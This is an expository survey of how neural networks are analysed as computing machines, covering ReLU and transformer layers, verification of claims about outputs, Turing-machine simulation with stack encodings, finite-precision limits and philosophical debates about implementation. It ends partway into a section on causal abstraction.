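# Formal reasoning about what neural networks compute

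## Networks, abstract machines and exact claims

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates by arithmetic, using a fixed list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs on example data are good enough, so no person writes down the network's procedure in readable form. The weights still determine the function completely. Given an input, every intermediate value follows from multiplications, additions and a few simple non-linear operations. One can therefore ask the same questions about a network that computer scientists have long asked about programs, namely which procedure it carries out and what one can prove about its outputs.

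Most of the tools come from two older fields, automata theory and formal verification. Automata theory studies idealised computing machines. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) traces the general technique for turning a finite-state machine into a neural network to Marvin Minsky's 1954 doctoral thesis. Formal verification means proving that a program meets a mathematically stated requirement. Bollig applies it to neural networks, reasoning that a network, although nobody wrote it, still follows a precise sequence of instructions.

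### Three architectures

A feedforward network sends a vector (an ordered list of numbers) through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix A, adds a bias vector b and applies an activation function f:

layer(x) = f(Ax + b)

Each coordinate of the result is one neuron, and the neurons' values on a particular input are the network's activations. In a ReLU network, f is either the identity or the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

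Bollig gives a small example with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. Its weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and its biases are zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)
output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

This network computes the larger of its two inputs. If x₂ is positive or zero, then h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = 0. If x₂ is negative, then h₂ = 0 and h₃ = −x₂. In both cases h₂ − h₃ = x₂, so the output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. When x₁ is the larger input, this equals (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. Otherwise, the ReLU gives zero and the output is x₂. This proof covers every pair of real numbers and doesn't require running the network.

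A recurrent network handles a sequence x₁, x₂, … one item at a time and carries a hidden vector h from each step to the next:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b), yₜ = g(V hₜ + c)

Here yₜ is the output at step t. The weights W, U, V, b and c stay the same at every step, so one network can process sequences of any length. Bollig suggests viewing such a network as an automaton with infinitely many states, one for each possible hidden vector.

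The transformer, the architecture behind large language models, works on all positions of a sequence side by side. It first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, usually with some information about its position added. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, set out the common variants. In the "pre-norm" variant, a layer changes the vector xᵢ at position i in two steps:

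x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(N(x))ᵢ
x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + F(N(x′ᵢ))

F is a small ReLU network, the same at every position. N is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its coordinates have mean zero and roughly unit variance, and then applies a learned scale γ and offset β to each coordinate:

N(x) = γ · (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + β

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O. It gives every pair of positions a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to one (an operation called softmax), and takes a weighted average:

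sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d
αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)
headᵢ = O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V xⱼ

The number d is the dimension of the vectors Q xᵢ. A layer normally has several heads and adds their results. In models that generate text, a mask restricts j to positions no later than i.

Both steps of a layer add to the vector rather than replace it. So at any depth, the vector at a position is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers added there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel between layers, where what one layer adds stays available until a later layer cancels it. Engineers adopted these additive connections mainly because networks perform better with them, but they also affect which functions a transformer can express, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points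 out.

A transformer can also compute the maximum, but whether the result is exact depends on how attention is defined. Bollig constructs an attention head that scores each position by the number stored there and returns a weighted average of those numbers. Theorists often replace softmax with "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score, and the head then returns the exact maximum of a sequence of any length. With softmax, the same head gives the sequence 3, 2 weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 and returns about 2.73. Strobl and colleagues report an argument by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that, with a fixed number of bits, a head cannot spread its attention evenly over a long enough string, because every weight rounds down to zero. An exact claim about a network therefore has to specify both the type of attention and the number format.

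### Abstract machines and decision problems

A finite automaton has a fixed, finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of these states after reading the whole string. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough to check whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The automaton changes state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0.

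A finite automaton cannot check that brackets balance when they may nest to any depth, because it would need a different state for each depth. A machine with a stack can do this. A stack is a memory where items can be added or removed only at the top. The machine adds an item for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. It accepts if the stack is empty at the end and it never had to remove an item from an empty stack.

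A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an unbounded tape, divided into cells that hold one symbol each. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under a movable head. Based on that symbol and its current state, it writes a symbol, moves the head one cell left or right, and enters its next state. The Turing machine is the standard model of what an algorithm can compute.

A machine's configuration is its control state and the contents of its memory, which together with any new input determine its next step. For a finite automaton, this is just the state. For a Turing machine, it is the state, the tape and the position of the head. A computation is a sequence of configurations. On the string 1101, for example, the bit-counting automaton passes through even, odd, even, even, odd. Comparing a network with a machine requires comparing the network's activations with such a sequence.

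A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances. An example is whether a given ReLU network's output exceeds a given number c for some input between 0 and 10. A problem is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every instance, and undecidable otherwise. NP contains the decidable problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the instance. In the example, an input that pushes the output above c is such a certificate, because a computer can check it by running the network. The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have such certificates. Whether the output stays at or below c on every input in the range is a coNP problem, since a single counterexample proves the answer is no.

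A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one. Bollig shows that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether a suitable input exists is NP-complete and deciding whether a property holds for all inputs is coNP-complete, while some basic questions about recurrent networks are undecidable.

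### What "it computes the maximum" can mean

Bollig sets a second network beside the one that computes the maximum. It has the same shape, but its weights look more like what training leaves behind:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

This untidy network returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). It seems to roughly compute the maximum. Whether it does depends on what kind of claim we mean.

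A universal claim is a statement about every input in a stated set. Bollig writes the strictest version as a logical formula: for all x₁, x₂ and y, if the network returns y on (x₁, x₂), then y = max(x₁, x₂). The hand-set network satisfies this formula, but the untidy network fails it because it returns 0.07 on (0, 0), where the maximum is 0. If the set is all real numbers, the untidy network still fails when a fixed margin of error is allowed. On (−10, −10), all three hidden neurons are zero and the output is 0.07, which is off by more than 10, and larger negative inputs make the error arbitrarily large.

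Suppose instead that both inputs lie between 0 and 10. On this square h₁ never switches off, and the other two neurons divide the square into three triangles. Within each triangle the network is an ordinary linear formula:

| Part of the square | Output of the untidy network | Output minus true maximum |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ≥ x₁ | −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07 | 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂ |
| 0.0885x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07 | 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂ |
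| x₂ ≤ 0.0885x₁ | 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07 | 0.07 + 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ |

A linear function on a triangle takes its extreme values at the corners, so it is enough to check five points. The errors are 0.07 at (0, 0), 0.042 at (0, 10), −0.006 at (10, 10), about 0.011 at (10, 0.885) and 0.853 at (10, 0). These values prove that the output is within 0.853 of the maximum for every pair in the square. The point (10, 0) is a counterexample to the same claim with a margin of 0.5.

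The table also shows the cause of the failure. Over most of the square, the untidy network does nearly what the hand-set one does, which is to add x₂ to the positive part of x₁ − x₂. The failure occurs in a thin sliver where x₂ is less than about 9% of x₁, because h₂ switches off there and h₁ alone is a poor substitute for x₂.

A proven universal claim holds for every input in the set, including inputs an adversary picks. The proof does not cover inputs outside the set.

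An average-case claim needs a probability distribution over inputs. If every pair in the square is equally likely, the untidy network's average error is about 0.04. This figure suits a user who will feed in many such pairs and cares about the total error. It also limits how common large errors can be. Errors above 0.5 can occur on at most about 9% of the square, and they actually occur on about 0.84% of it. But the average doesn't bound the error on any single pair, and it holds only for the distribution it came from. If x₂ is always 0 and x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, the average error rises to 0.46.

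A sampled test is even weaker, because it checks only the inputs that were drawn. If a tester draws a hundred random pairs from the square and counts an error above 0.5 as a failure, the untidy network has a 43% chance of producing no failures. A tester who sees no failures can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate under the same distribution is below about 3%. That conclusion would be correct here, but the network could still be wrong on (10, 0) every time.

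Testing proves a claim about a set of inputs only when the set is small enough to test in full. The untidy network can be tested on all 121 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 10. Rounded to the nearest whole number, its output is right for 116 of them and wrong for (6, 0), (7, 0), (8, 0), (9, 0) and (10, 0). There are more than 10³⁰ strings of a hundred bits, which is too many to test.

The maximum is an unusually convenient example because a formula gives the right answer. Most tasks have no such formula. Nobody can specify exactly which images show a dog, and, as Bollig remarks, anyone who could would probably not need a network. People can, however, state partial requirements exactly. Robustness requires that, for every image in a given set, changing the pixel values by no more than a total of ε leaves the predicted class the same. Fairness requires that two loan applicants who differ only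 in gender or ethnicity get the same decision. One can also require that a small network choose the same class as a large one on every input in some set, so that the small one can safely replace the large one on those inputs. Proving that a network meets one of these requirements does not prove that its answers are correct.

### Three questions

Reading a network's activations as the states of a machine requires a state encoding, which maps the machine's configurations to the network's activations so that the activations follow the machine's steps. If such an encoding exists, the network implements the machine. For the untidy network, the reading "x₂, plus the positive part of x₁ − x₂" is close but not exact, and it fails completely in one corner of the square.

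A good interpretation of the activations may shorten a proof about the network's behaviour, as it did for the hand-set network, but it isn't always necessary. The five-corner argument used only the weights, so someone who didn't know what the network was for could have made it.

The untidy network splits its square into three pieces, few enough to check by hand, but larger networks can have far too many. Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. For a hundred neurons, that limit is more than 10³⁰.

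## How a machine's state can be encoded in numbers

A recurrent network with a single hidden number h can follow the two-state automaton that checks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Let h be 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd", and let the network update h on each input bit x by

h′ = ReLU(h − x) + ReLU(x − h)

The right-hand side is the distance between h and x, so an input of 1 flips h and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. On the input 1101, h takes the values 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, which are the automaton's states under this code.

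A state encoding is the general form of such a code. Write step(c) for the configuration that follows c, and N for one update of the network. A state encoding is a function enc from configurations to activation vectors such that

N(enc(c)) = enc(step(c)) for every configuration c

Encoding a configuration and then running the network gives the same vector as running the machine and then encoding the result. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the two results agree after any number of steps. If the machine reads an input symbol x at each step, both N and step take x as an extra argument. Some constructions need a fixed number of network updates for each machine step, but the argument is essentially the same.

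The encoding must also map different configurations to different vectors. Otherwise it could map every configuration to the zero vector, and a network that always returns zero would satisfy the equation for every machine.

The equation constrains the network only at vectors that encode a state. In the example, h = 0.3 encodes neither state, so the definition doesn't restrict what the network does there.

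Finite automata are easy to encode, for instance with one neuron per state, but machines with unbounded memory are harder. Early theorists used threshold neurons, which output only 0 or 1. A network of n such neurons has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns, so it can't represent the infinitely many possible contents of a stack or a tape. A fixed number of neurons can do so only if at least one activation can take infinitely many values. The memory can then be stored in the digits of that activation.

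### Storing a stack in one number

The obvious way to encode a stack of bits as a number is to write the bits after a binary point, top bit first. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.101 in binary, which is 5/8. This encoding fails for two reasons.

Different memory contents can be encoded as the same number. In binary, 0.0111… with endless 1s equals 0.1000…, just as 0.4999… equals 0.5 in decimal, so the infinite tapes 0111… and 1000… both become 1/2. The finite stacks (1), (1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) also all become 1/2.

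Second, reading the top bit is discontinuous. The bit is 0 for every number below 1/2 and jumps to 1 at 1/2. A stack with a 0 on top of n − 1 ones has the code 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ. A continuous function that returns 0 there and 1 at 1/2 must have an average slope of 2ⁿ between those two points. A ReLU network with fixed weights has a maximum slope, so it returns the wrong bit for some stack once n is large enough.

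Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, avoid both problems by writing the stack in base 4 and using only the digits 1 and 3. A 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1, a 1 becomes the digit 3, and the empty stack is the number 0:

enc(b₁ b₂ … bₙ) = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2bₙ + 1)/4ⁿ

The stack 1, 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. The stack operations are now all simple arithmetic plus a clamp σ, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. Two ReLUs are enough to build the clamp, because σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

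top(x) = σ(4x − 2)
nonempty(x) = σ(4x)
push(x, b) = (x + 2b + 1)/4
pop(x) = 4x − 2·top(x) − 1

For x = 0.8125, the expression 4x − 2 equals 1.25, which the clamp cuts to 1, the correct top bit. Popping gives 4x − 3 = 0.25, the code of a stack holding a single 0. Pushing a 1 onto the original stack instead gives (0.8125 + 3)/4 = 0.953125, which is 3/4 + 3/16 + 1/64, the code of 1, 1, 0.

Every stack with a 0 on top has a code between 1/4 and 1/2, and every stack with a 1 on top has a code between 3/4 and 1. The reading operation works because no stack, however long, has a code strictly between 1/2 and 3/4. The clamped line 4x − 2 rises from 0 to 1 across this gap, and its slope is 4 for stacks of any length.

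### Simulating a Turing machine

Two stacks can represent a machine's tape. One holds the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first, and the other holds the symbol under the head and everything to its right. To write a symbol and move right, the machine pops the right stack and pushes the new symbol onto the left one. Suppose the left stack is 1, 0 and the right stack is 0, 1, so their codes are 0.8125 and 0.4375. If the machine replaces the 0 under the head with a 1 and moves right, the codes become (0.8125 + 3)/4 = 0.953125 and 4 × 0.4375 − 1 = 0.75.

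The remaining problem is to make the network pop a stack in some situations and leave it alone in others. If a control bit c is 1 for "pop" and 0 otherwise, the new value is c times the popped value plus (1 − c) times the old value. This formula multiplies activations with each other, but a layer can only add up activations multiplied by fixed weights. In 1987, Jordan Pollack described a universal network that multiplied activations, and he conjectured that multiplication was necessary.

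Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, showed that it isn't. They use large negative terms to switch off the unwanted branch. In the base-4 version, the update of a stack code q is

q′ = σ( σ(4q − 2·top(q) + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c) )

If c = 1, the second inner term is σ(q − 1) = 0, and the first is 4q − 2·top(q) − 1, which is the stack after the pop. If c = 0, the first inner term is 0 because its argument is at most 0, so the result is q. For the stack 0.8125, the formula gives 0.25 when c = 1 and 0.8125 when c = 0.

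The 1991 paper encoded stacks in binary, not yet in base 4. Its stacks contain only one kind of symbol, so they are counters, and a count of s becomes the binary number 0.11…1 with s ones. Binary works here because the network only has to distinguish an empty stack (0) from a non-empty one (1/2 or more). Three counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, but Siegelmann and Sontag later noted that this unary code causes an exponential slowdown. A tape of n bits becomes a count of up to about 2ⁿ, and a counter changes by only one at each step.

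The base-4 code removes the slowdown. If a Turing machine takes T steps on an input w, the 1992 network takes 4T steps plus a number of steps proportional to the length of w. When all the weights are fractions, a Turing machine can also do the network's arithmetic, so these networks compute exactly what Turing machines compute. The step count somewhat understates the network's work, because one update counts as one step no matter how many digits the activations have by then.

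A universal Turing machine takes another machine's program as part of its input and runs it, so a network that simulates one can run any program. The upper bound on the number of neurons such a network needs was 100,000 in 1991 and 1,058 in 1992. Siegelmann and Margenstern (1999), in *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality*, record later bounds of 886, 96 and 25. Their network has nine neurons, of which three hold fractions and six are always 0 or 1. It reaches this size by again allowing some multiplication, though only of a fraction by bits. It runs much more slowly than a Turing machine because it simulates a very simple rewriting system that needs many steps for each step of a Turing machine.

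The base-4 code is one of many that work. Yang's lecture slides, *Turing Machines and RNNs*, use base 3 and a separate number for each tape symbol. Pushing a symbol divides all the numbers by 3 and adds 2/3 to that symbol's number. That number is then at least 2/3 while the others are at most 1/3, which again leaves a gap for a clamp. Yang's hidden vector consists of the control state, the left stack, the symbol under the head and the right stack. The update has one term for each rule of the Turing machine, and each term t passes through the gate ReLU(t + b − 1). For any t between 0 and 1, the gate returns t if the bit b is 1 and 0 if b is 0. Only the rule that applies has b = 1, so the sum over all rules is the next configuration.

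### Gödel encodings and what depends on them

Another line of work arrives at similar networks through the theory of dynamical systems. Around 1990, Cristopher Moore treated a machine's tape as a sequence of symbols with a dot marking the head's position. Each step of the machine rewrites a few symbols near the dot and then moves the dot. Encoding the symbols on each side of the dot as a number between 0 and 1 turns the tape into a point in a square, and the machine into a rule for moving points around the square.

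The symbols near the dot determine which small rectangle of the square the point lies in. Within each rectangle, the step multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor and adds a constant. Carmantini, beim Graben and colleagues (2016), in *A modular architecture for transparent computation in Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended Moore's scheme to machines that can replace a string with one of a different length, and turned the result into recurrent networks. One layer stores the point, another selects the rectangle, and a third applies that rectangle's formula. The machine's rules directly determine the weights, so the networks are not trained. The network takes one step for each of the machine's steps.

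The numbers come from a Gödel encoding, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who turned formulas into numbers. For an alphabet of m symbols, one first assigns a digit γ(a) from 0 to m − 1 to each symbol a. A string a₁a₂a₃… then becomes

γ(a₁)/m + γ(a₂)/m² + γ(a₃)/m³ + …

The assignment γ is arbitrary, and any permutation of the digits gives an equally good code. The choice doesn't matter if one only wants the network's answer, but it matters a great deal when comparing the network's activations with brain measurements, as Carmantini and colleagues wanted to do. They built a network that parses sentences of a kind that tends to mislead readers, used its activations to compute synthetic brain potentials, and related these to potentials recorded from people reading such sentences. If an arbitrary choice of digits changes the synthetic signal, a match with the recordings might be an accident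 of that choice.

*Invariants for neural automata* (Uria-Albizuri, Carmantini and colleagues, 2023) works out which quantities are safe. Its test case is a small parser for sentences of the form noun phrase (NP), verb (V), noun phrase, such as "the dog chased the cat". The parser keeps a stack of the parts it expects. It starts with S, for a whole sentence, replaces S with NP and VP (a verb phrase), replaces VP with V and NP, and removes the top of the stack whenever it matches the next part of the input. The table gives the two encoded numbers at each step under the paper's two codes. In code A, the stack symbols NP, V, VP and S have the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the input symbols NP and V have the digits 1 and 2. In code B, the stack digits are 4, 3, 1 and 2 and the input digits are 2 and 1, in the same order of symbols.

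| Stack (top first) | Remaining input | Code A: stack, input | Code B: stack, input |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | NP V NP | 0.80, 0.59 | 0.40, 0.85 |
| NP VP | NP V NP | 0.32, 0.59 | 0.84, 0.85 |
| VP | V NP | 0.60, 0.78 | 0.20, 0.56 |
| V NP | V NP | 0.44, 0.78 | 0.76, 0.56 |
| NP | NP | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.67 |
| empty | empty | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The machine does the same thing under both codes, but the average of the two numbers changes differently. In the first step it falls from 0.70 to 0.46 under code A and rises from 0.63 to 0.85 under code B. Uria-Albizuri and colleagues ran the full network of 72 neurons with both codes and found that its mean activation also depends strongly on the code. The earlier study had computed its synthetic brain potentials from mean activation.

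A change of code does preserve the pattern of equality, meaning the record of which positions in a string hold the same symbol. In the string aaabcabc, positions 1, 2, 3 and 6 match, as do 4 and 7, and 5 and 8. Uria-Albizuri and colleagues prove that a change of code can turn one string into another exactly when the two have the same length and the same pattern. Of the 6,561 strings of eight letters over a three-letter alphabet, only six have this pattern. A measurement is therefore independent of the code only if it gives the same value to all strings that share a pattern. The researchers defined such a measurement on the parser, and it gave identical values under both codes at all six steps.

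Such measurements avoid one source of false matches, but they can only show that a symbol recurs, not which symbol it is. A stack holding only NP and a stack holding only V have the same pattern, although the parser treats them differently. One has to know the code to recover that difference from the activations.

### A network of width 4

Gödel encodings use every digit, so they have no gaps. With three symbols, 1/3 and a number just below it can represent strings that differ in their first symbol. A rule that treats the two strings differently may need a jump at 1/3, which a ReLU network can't produce because it computes a continuous function. The base-4 code avoids this by leaving most numbers unused, but then it is unclear what the network does when it starts from an unused number.

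Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, answer this question with a theorem. They consider a ReLU network N that maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four numbers between 0 and 1. Its width is 4, meaning that no hidden layer has more than four neurons. The network has no other input. One chooses a starting vector x and applies N again and again. A configuration has the code

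enc(c) = (left tape, state and right tape, 0, 0)

The first number encodes the left tape in base 4, using the digits 1 and 3. The second begins with a few digits that identify the control state (two digits are enough for ten states), followed by the right tape. The third is working space, and the fourth is a warning flag.

The theorem covers every deterministic Turing machine M with a binary alphabet. An algorithm can construct a single network N of width 4 from M in polynomial time, and the number of layers in N is polynomial in the size of M. The network has two properties:

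1. For some constant C, and for every infinite binary tape and every t, applying N exactly C·t times to the encoded starting configuration gives the code of M's configuration after t steps.
2. The fourth number never decreases and never exceeds 1. If it starts at 0, it is still 0 after k applications exactly when every tape digit that the head has visited so far is a 1 or a 3 and the state digits have always identified a real state.

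If M is a universal Turing machine, the resulting fixed network can run any program on any input, with both encoded in the starting vector. This width isn't comparable with the neuron counts above, because each application of N passes through many layers.

The simulation in property 1 needs only width 3, as Bournez and colleagues showed in 2025. The fourth number is for starting vectors that encode nothing, which is nearly all of them. Codes use only two of the four possible digits, so those with n digits lie in 2ⁿ intervals of length 4⁻ⁿ. The total length of these intervals is 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

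A ReLU network that moves every starting vector to a valid code must send them all to the same code, so it cannot usefully repair a bad one. This is because ReLU networks are continuous, and Bournez and colleagues prove that every continuous map from a convex region into the set of valid codes is constant. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a box does. If such a map sent two points of a box to different codes, its output would have to move from one code to the other without a jump as the input moved along the line between the points. This is impossible because there is a gap between any two codes.

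The network therefore detects bad digits without repairing them. The detector is the function

err(z) = ReLU(1 − z) + ReLU(1/2 − |z − 5/2|)

For z between 0 and 4, this error is zero when z lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and positive elsewhere. When z is 4 times a tape number, these two ranges correspond to the leading digits 1 and 3. Each time N is applied, before simulating anything, it computes this error for both halves of the tape and a similar error for the state digits. It then sets the flag to the largest of these errors and the flag's old value. No ReLU network can check infinitely many digits at once, but the simulation shifts the tape as it runs, so N checks each digit when it comes to the front.

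Bournez and colleagues give two examples. The number 1/3 is 0.111… in base 4, so it encodes a tape of zeros. Four times 1/3 lies between 1 and 2, so the error is zero, and the same holds at every later step. The number 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, whose leading digit, 0, is invalid. Here z = 1/2 and the error is 1/2, so the flag rises to 1/2 and never falls below that.

A bad digit that the head never reaches isn't flagged, but this is harmless because the machine's behaviour doesn't depend on it. Without the flag, an invalid starting vector could reach the code of an accepting state for reasons unrelated to the machine. Bournez and colleagues rule this out, which lets them prove that several questions about networks on convex input regions are intractable or undecidable.

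### What finite precision leaves

All these simulations depend on exact arithmetic on numbers of any length. Also allowing arbitrary real numbers as weights gives absurd results. *Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) shows that such networks have unlimited computational power if they can run for exponential time. In polynomial time they have limits, but can still do more than Turing machines. Yang explains how the unlimited case works. For any set of strings, even one that no algorithm can recognise, there is a real number whose digits list every string in the set. A network with this number as a weight can decide whether a string belongs to the set by searching the list.

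Actual computers, by contrast, store each number with a fixed number of bits. In the base-4 code, every pop multiplies the stack number by 4, along with any error in it, so an error of e becomes about 4ᵏ·e after k pops. An error of one part in ten billion exceeds 1/4, the width of the gap between a 0 and a 1, after 16 pops. Bournez and colleagues point out that a network that only approximates the right update must be accurate to about 4⁻ᵏ to be reliable for k steps, so the network has to grow with the length of the computation.

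The standard 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. Each stack symbol uses two of them, so a number holds about 12 symbols. The 64-bit format has 53 significant digits, enough for 26 symbols, and the 16-bit format has 11, enough for 5.

If the items on the bracket-checking machine's stack are all 1s, the stack number after n opening brackets is 1 − 4⁻ⁿ. In 32-bit arithmetic, the number for 12 brackets is exact and is the largest number below 1 that the format can represent. The number for 13 brackets rounds to 1. Popping then gives 4 × 1 − 3 = 1 again, so the stack never empties, however many closing brackets follow. The network therefore correctly accepts 12 opening brackets followed by 12 closing ones, but wrongly rejects 13 opening brackets followed by 13 closing ones.

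For a finite automaton, a network can prevent errors from building up. If the states have the codes 0 and 1, a clamp can push 0.1 back to 0 and 0.9 back to 1 after every step. Bournez and colleagues explain why nothing similar works for an unbounded tape. Two tapes that agree on their first m symbols have codes at most 4⁻ᵐ apart, so no fixed distance separates all the codes, and on long tapes rounding to the nearest code can't reliably correct errors. The construction also needs the multiplication by 4, which brings the deeper digits to the front. Engineers make some iterated networks stable by requiring that updates never increase the distance between two vectors, and a network with this constraint cannot bring the digits forward in this way.

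A recurrent network with finite precision is a finite automaton. If its hidden vector has n numbers of b bits each, there are at most 2ⁿᵇ possible vectors, each of which is a state. For four 32-bit numbers, the limit is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Without input, such a network must return to an earlier vector within that many steps and then repeat the same cycle forever.

Siegelmann (1996) proves in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata* that recurrent networks can simulate any finite automaton using neurons with almost any activation function, provided the function approaches different limits for very negative and very positive inputs. Siegelmann and Margenstern cite results by others that noisy networks are typically no stronger than finite automata, and that some are weaker, recognizing only languages in which a fixed number of final symbols decides the answer. These weakest networks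 cannot simulate the even-or-odd automaton, because a single 1 at the start of a long string changes its answer. If every step has some chance of flipping the stored bit, the network eventually loses the information about that 1.

A laptop is also a finite automaton by this count, and programmers still find it useful to think of it as a Turing machine. That idealisation fits a network less well, because a laptop can use more storage without any change to its processor and can report an error when the storage is full. A network with fixed weights and a fixed number format can't add storage, and when a number needs more digits than the format allows, the network continues computing with a wrong value.

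The stack description is still useful as long as it includes the depth limit. A stack of at most 12 bits has 8,191 possible contents, so "a stack that works down to depth 12" is accurate and far shorter than a table of 8,191 states.

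## When a network counts as implementing a computation

The constructions so far started from an encoding and built a network to fit it. With a trained network, an analyst starts from the existing activations and looks for a machine whose steps they follow. A decoding, which maps activations back to machine states, is useful here because many activation vectors may represent the same state. But an analyst who may choose any decoding can interpret almost any system as following almost any machine, so "implements" means little unless something limits the choice.

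### Putnam's rock

Philosophers met this problem first. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. His target was the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program, which would then give the rock a mind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for automata that receive no input:

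1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing radiation from outside always affects it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. By premise 1, these sets don't overlap.
3. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
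4. Decode s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ as B. The rock then also goes through ABABABA.
5. The laws of physics and the outside influences on the rock determine how it gets from each minute to the next, so being in A causes it to enter B.
6. The rock therefore implements the automaton, and the same recipe works for any other automaton without input.

Chalmers accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 5. In his view, an implementation must go from A to B however it got into A. Putnam's argument shows only that the rock does so given everything that happened to it during those seven minutes. A slightly different environment could have pushed it into a state that the decoding doesn't cover. The automaton may also have rules that this run never uses, such as "from C, go to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam has matched the rock to a trace, meaning the sequence of states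 in one run, but not to the automaton. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies by defending the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program.

Chalmers himself shows, however, that requiring the right counterfactuals isn't enough. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably passes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, which stays at any setting it is in. With the dial at 1, we can decode the clock's successive states as an automaton's run from its starting state. If this run never visits some state P, we can decode the clock's states with the dial at 2 as the run from P, and continue with further settings until the decoding covers every state of the automaton. The system would then make the correct transition from any of its states. By this standard, every system with a clock and a dial implements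 every automaton without input.

Input makes this harder, because a clock's state doesn't depend on its input. But a system that records all its inputs is in a different state after every input sequence, so a decoding can map each record to the state the automaton would have reached. Chalmers compares a device that always outputs 0 with an automaton that computes whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the simple device is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the automaton. Neural networks are closest to this case, since their activations often preserve the whole input.

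### Structured states

Chalmers concludes that an automaton with unstructured states is the wrong kind of description. He replaces it with a machine whose state is a list of components, like the cells of a tape, and requires each component to occupy its own region of the physical system. Every combination of component values must lead to the right next values, even if no run produces that combination. A system that gives each component its own record of the inputs fails this test, because in most machines changing the second component would sometimes change what the first does next, but the first record grows in the same way whatever the second contains.

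A fake implementation can still satisfy the definition if every component copies the contents of all the components at every step. With three components, each component's record triples in length at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. No physical system could do this, but the definition allows it. To rule out such cases, Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring each state to be causally relevant, but he leaves the details open.

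He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict, because computers with virtual memory move a variable from place to place and still implement their programs. Simply dropping the requirement would be worse, because a structured machine would then be no harder to implement than an unstructured one. Shagrir raises a further difficulty, that one system might implement several complex automata at once. On the theory Putnam attacked, that system would then have several minds.

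### Causal abstraction

An experimenter can set any activation in a network to any value and then run the remaining layers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use such interventions to make Chalmers's idea precise. They describe the machine as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from earlier ones. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. The network implements the machine under a decoding dec if

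dec(run of the network with intervention i) = run of the machine with intervention i*

for every permitted i, where i* is the matching intervention on the machine. In other words, intervening on an activation and then decoding gives the same result as decoding and then intervening on the machine's variable.

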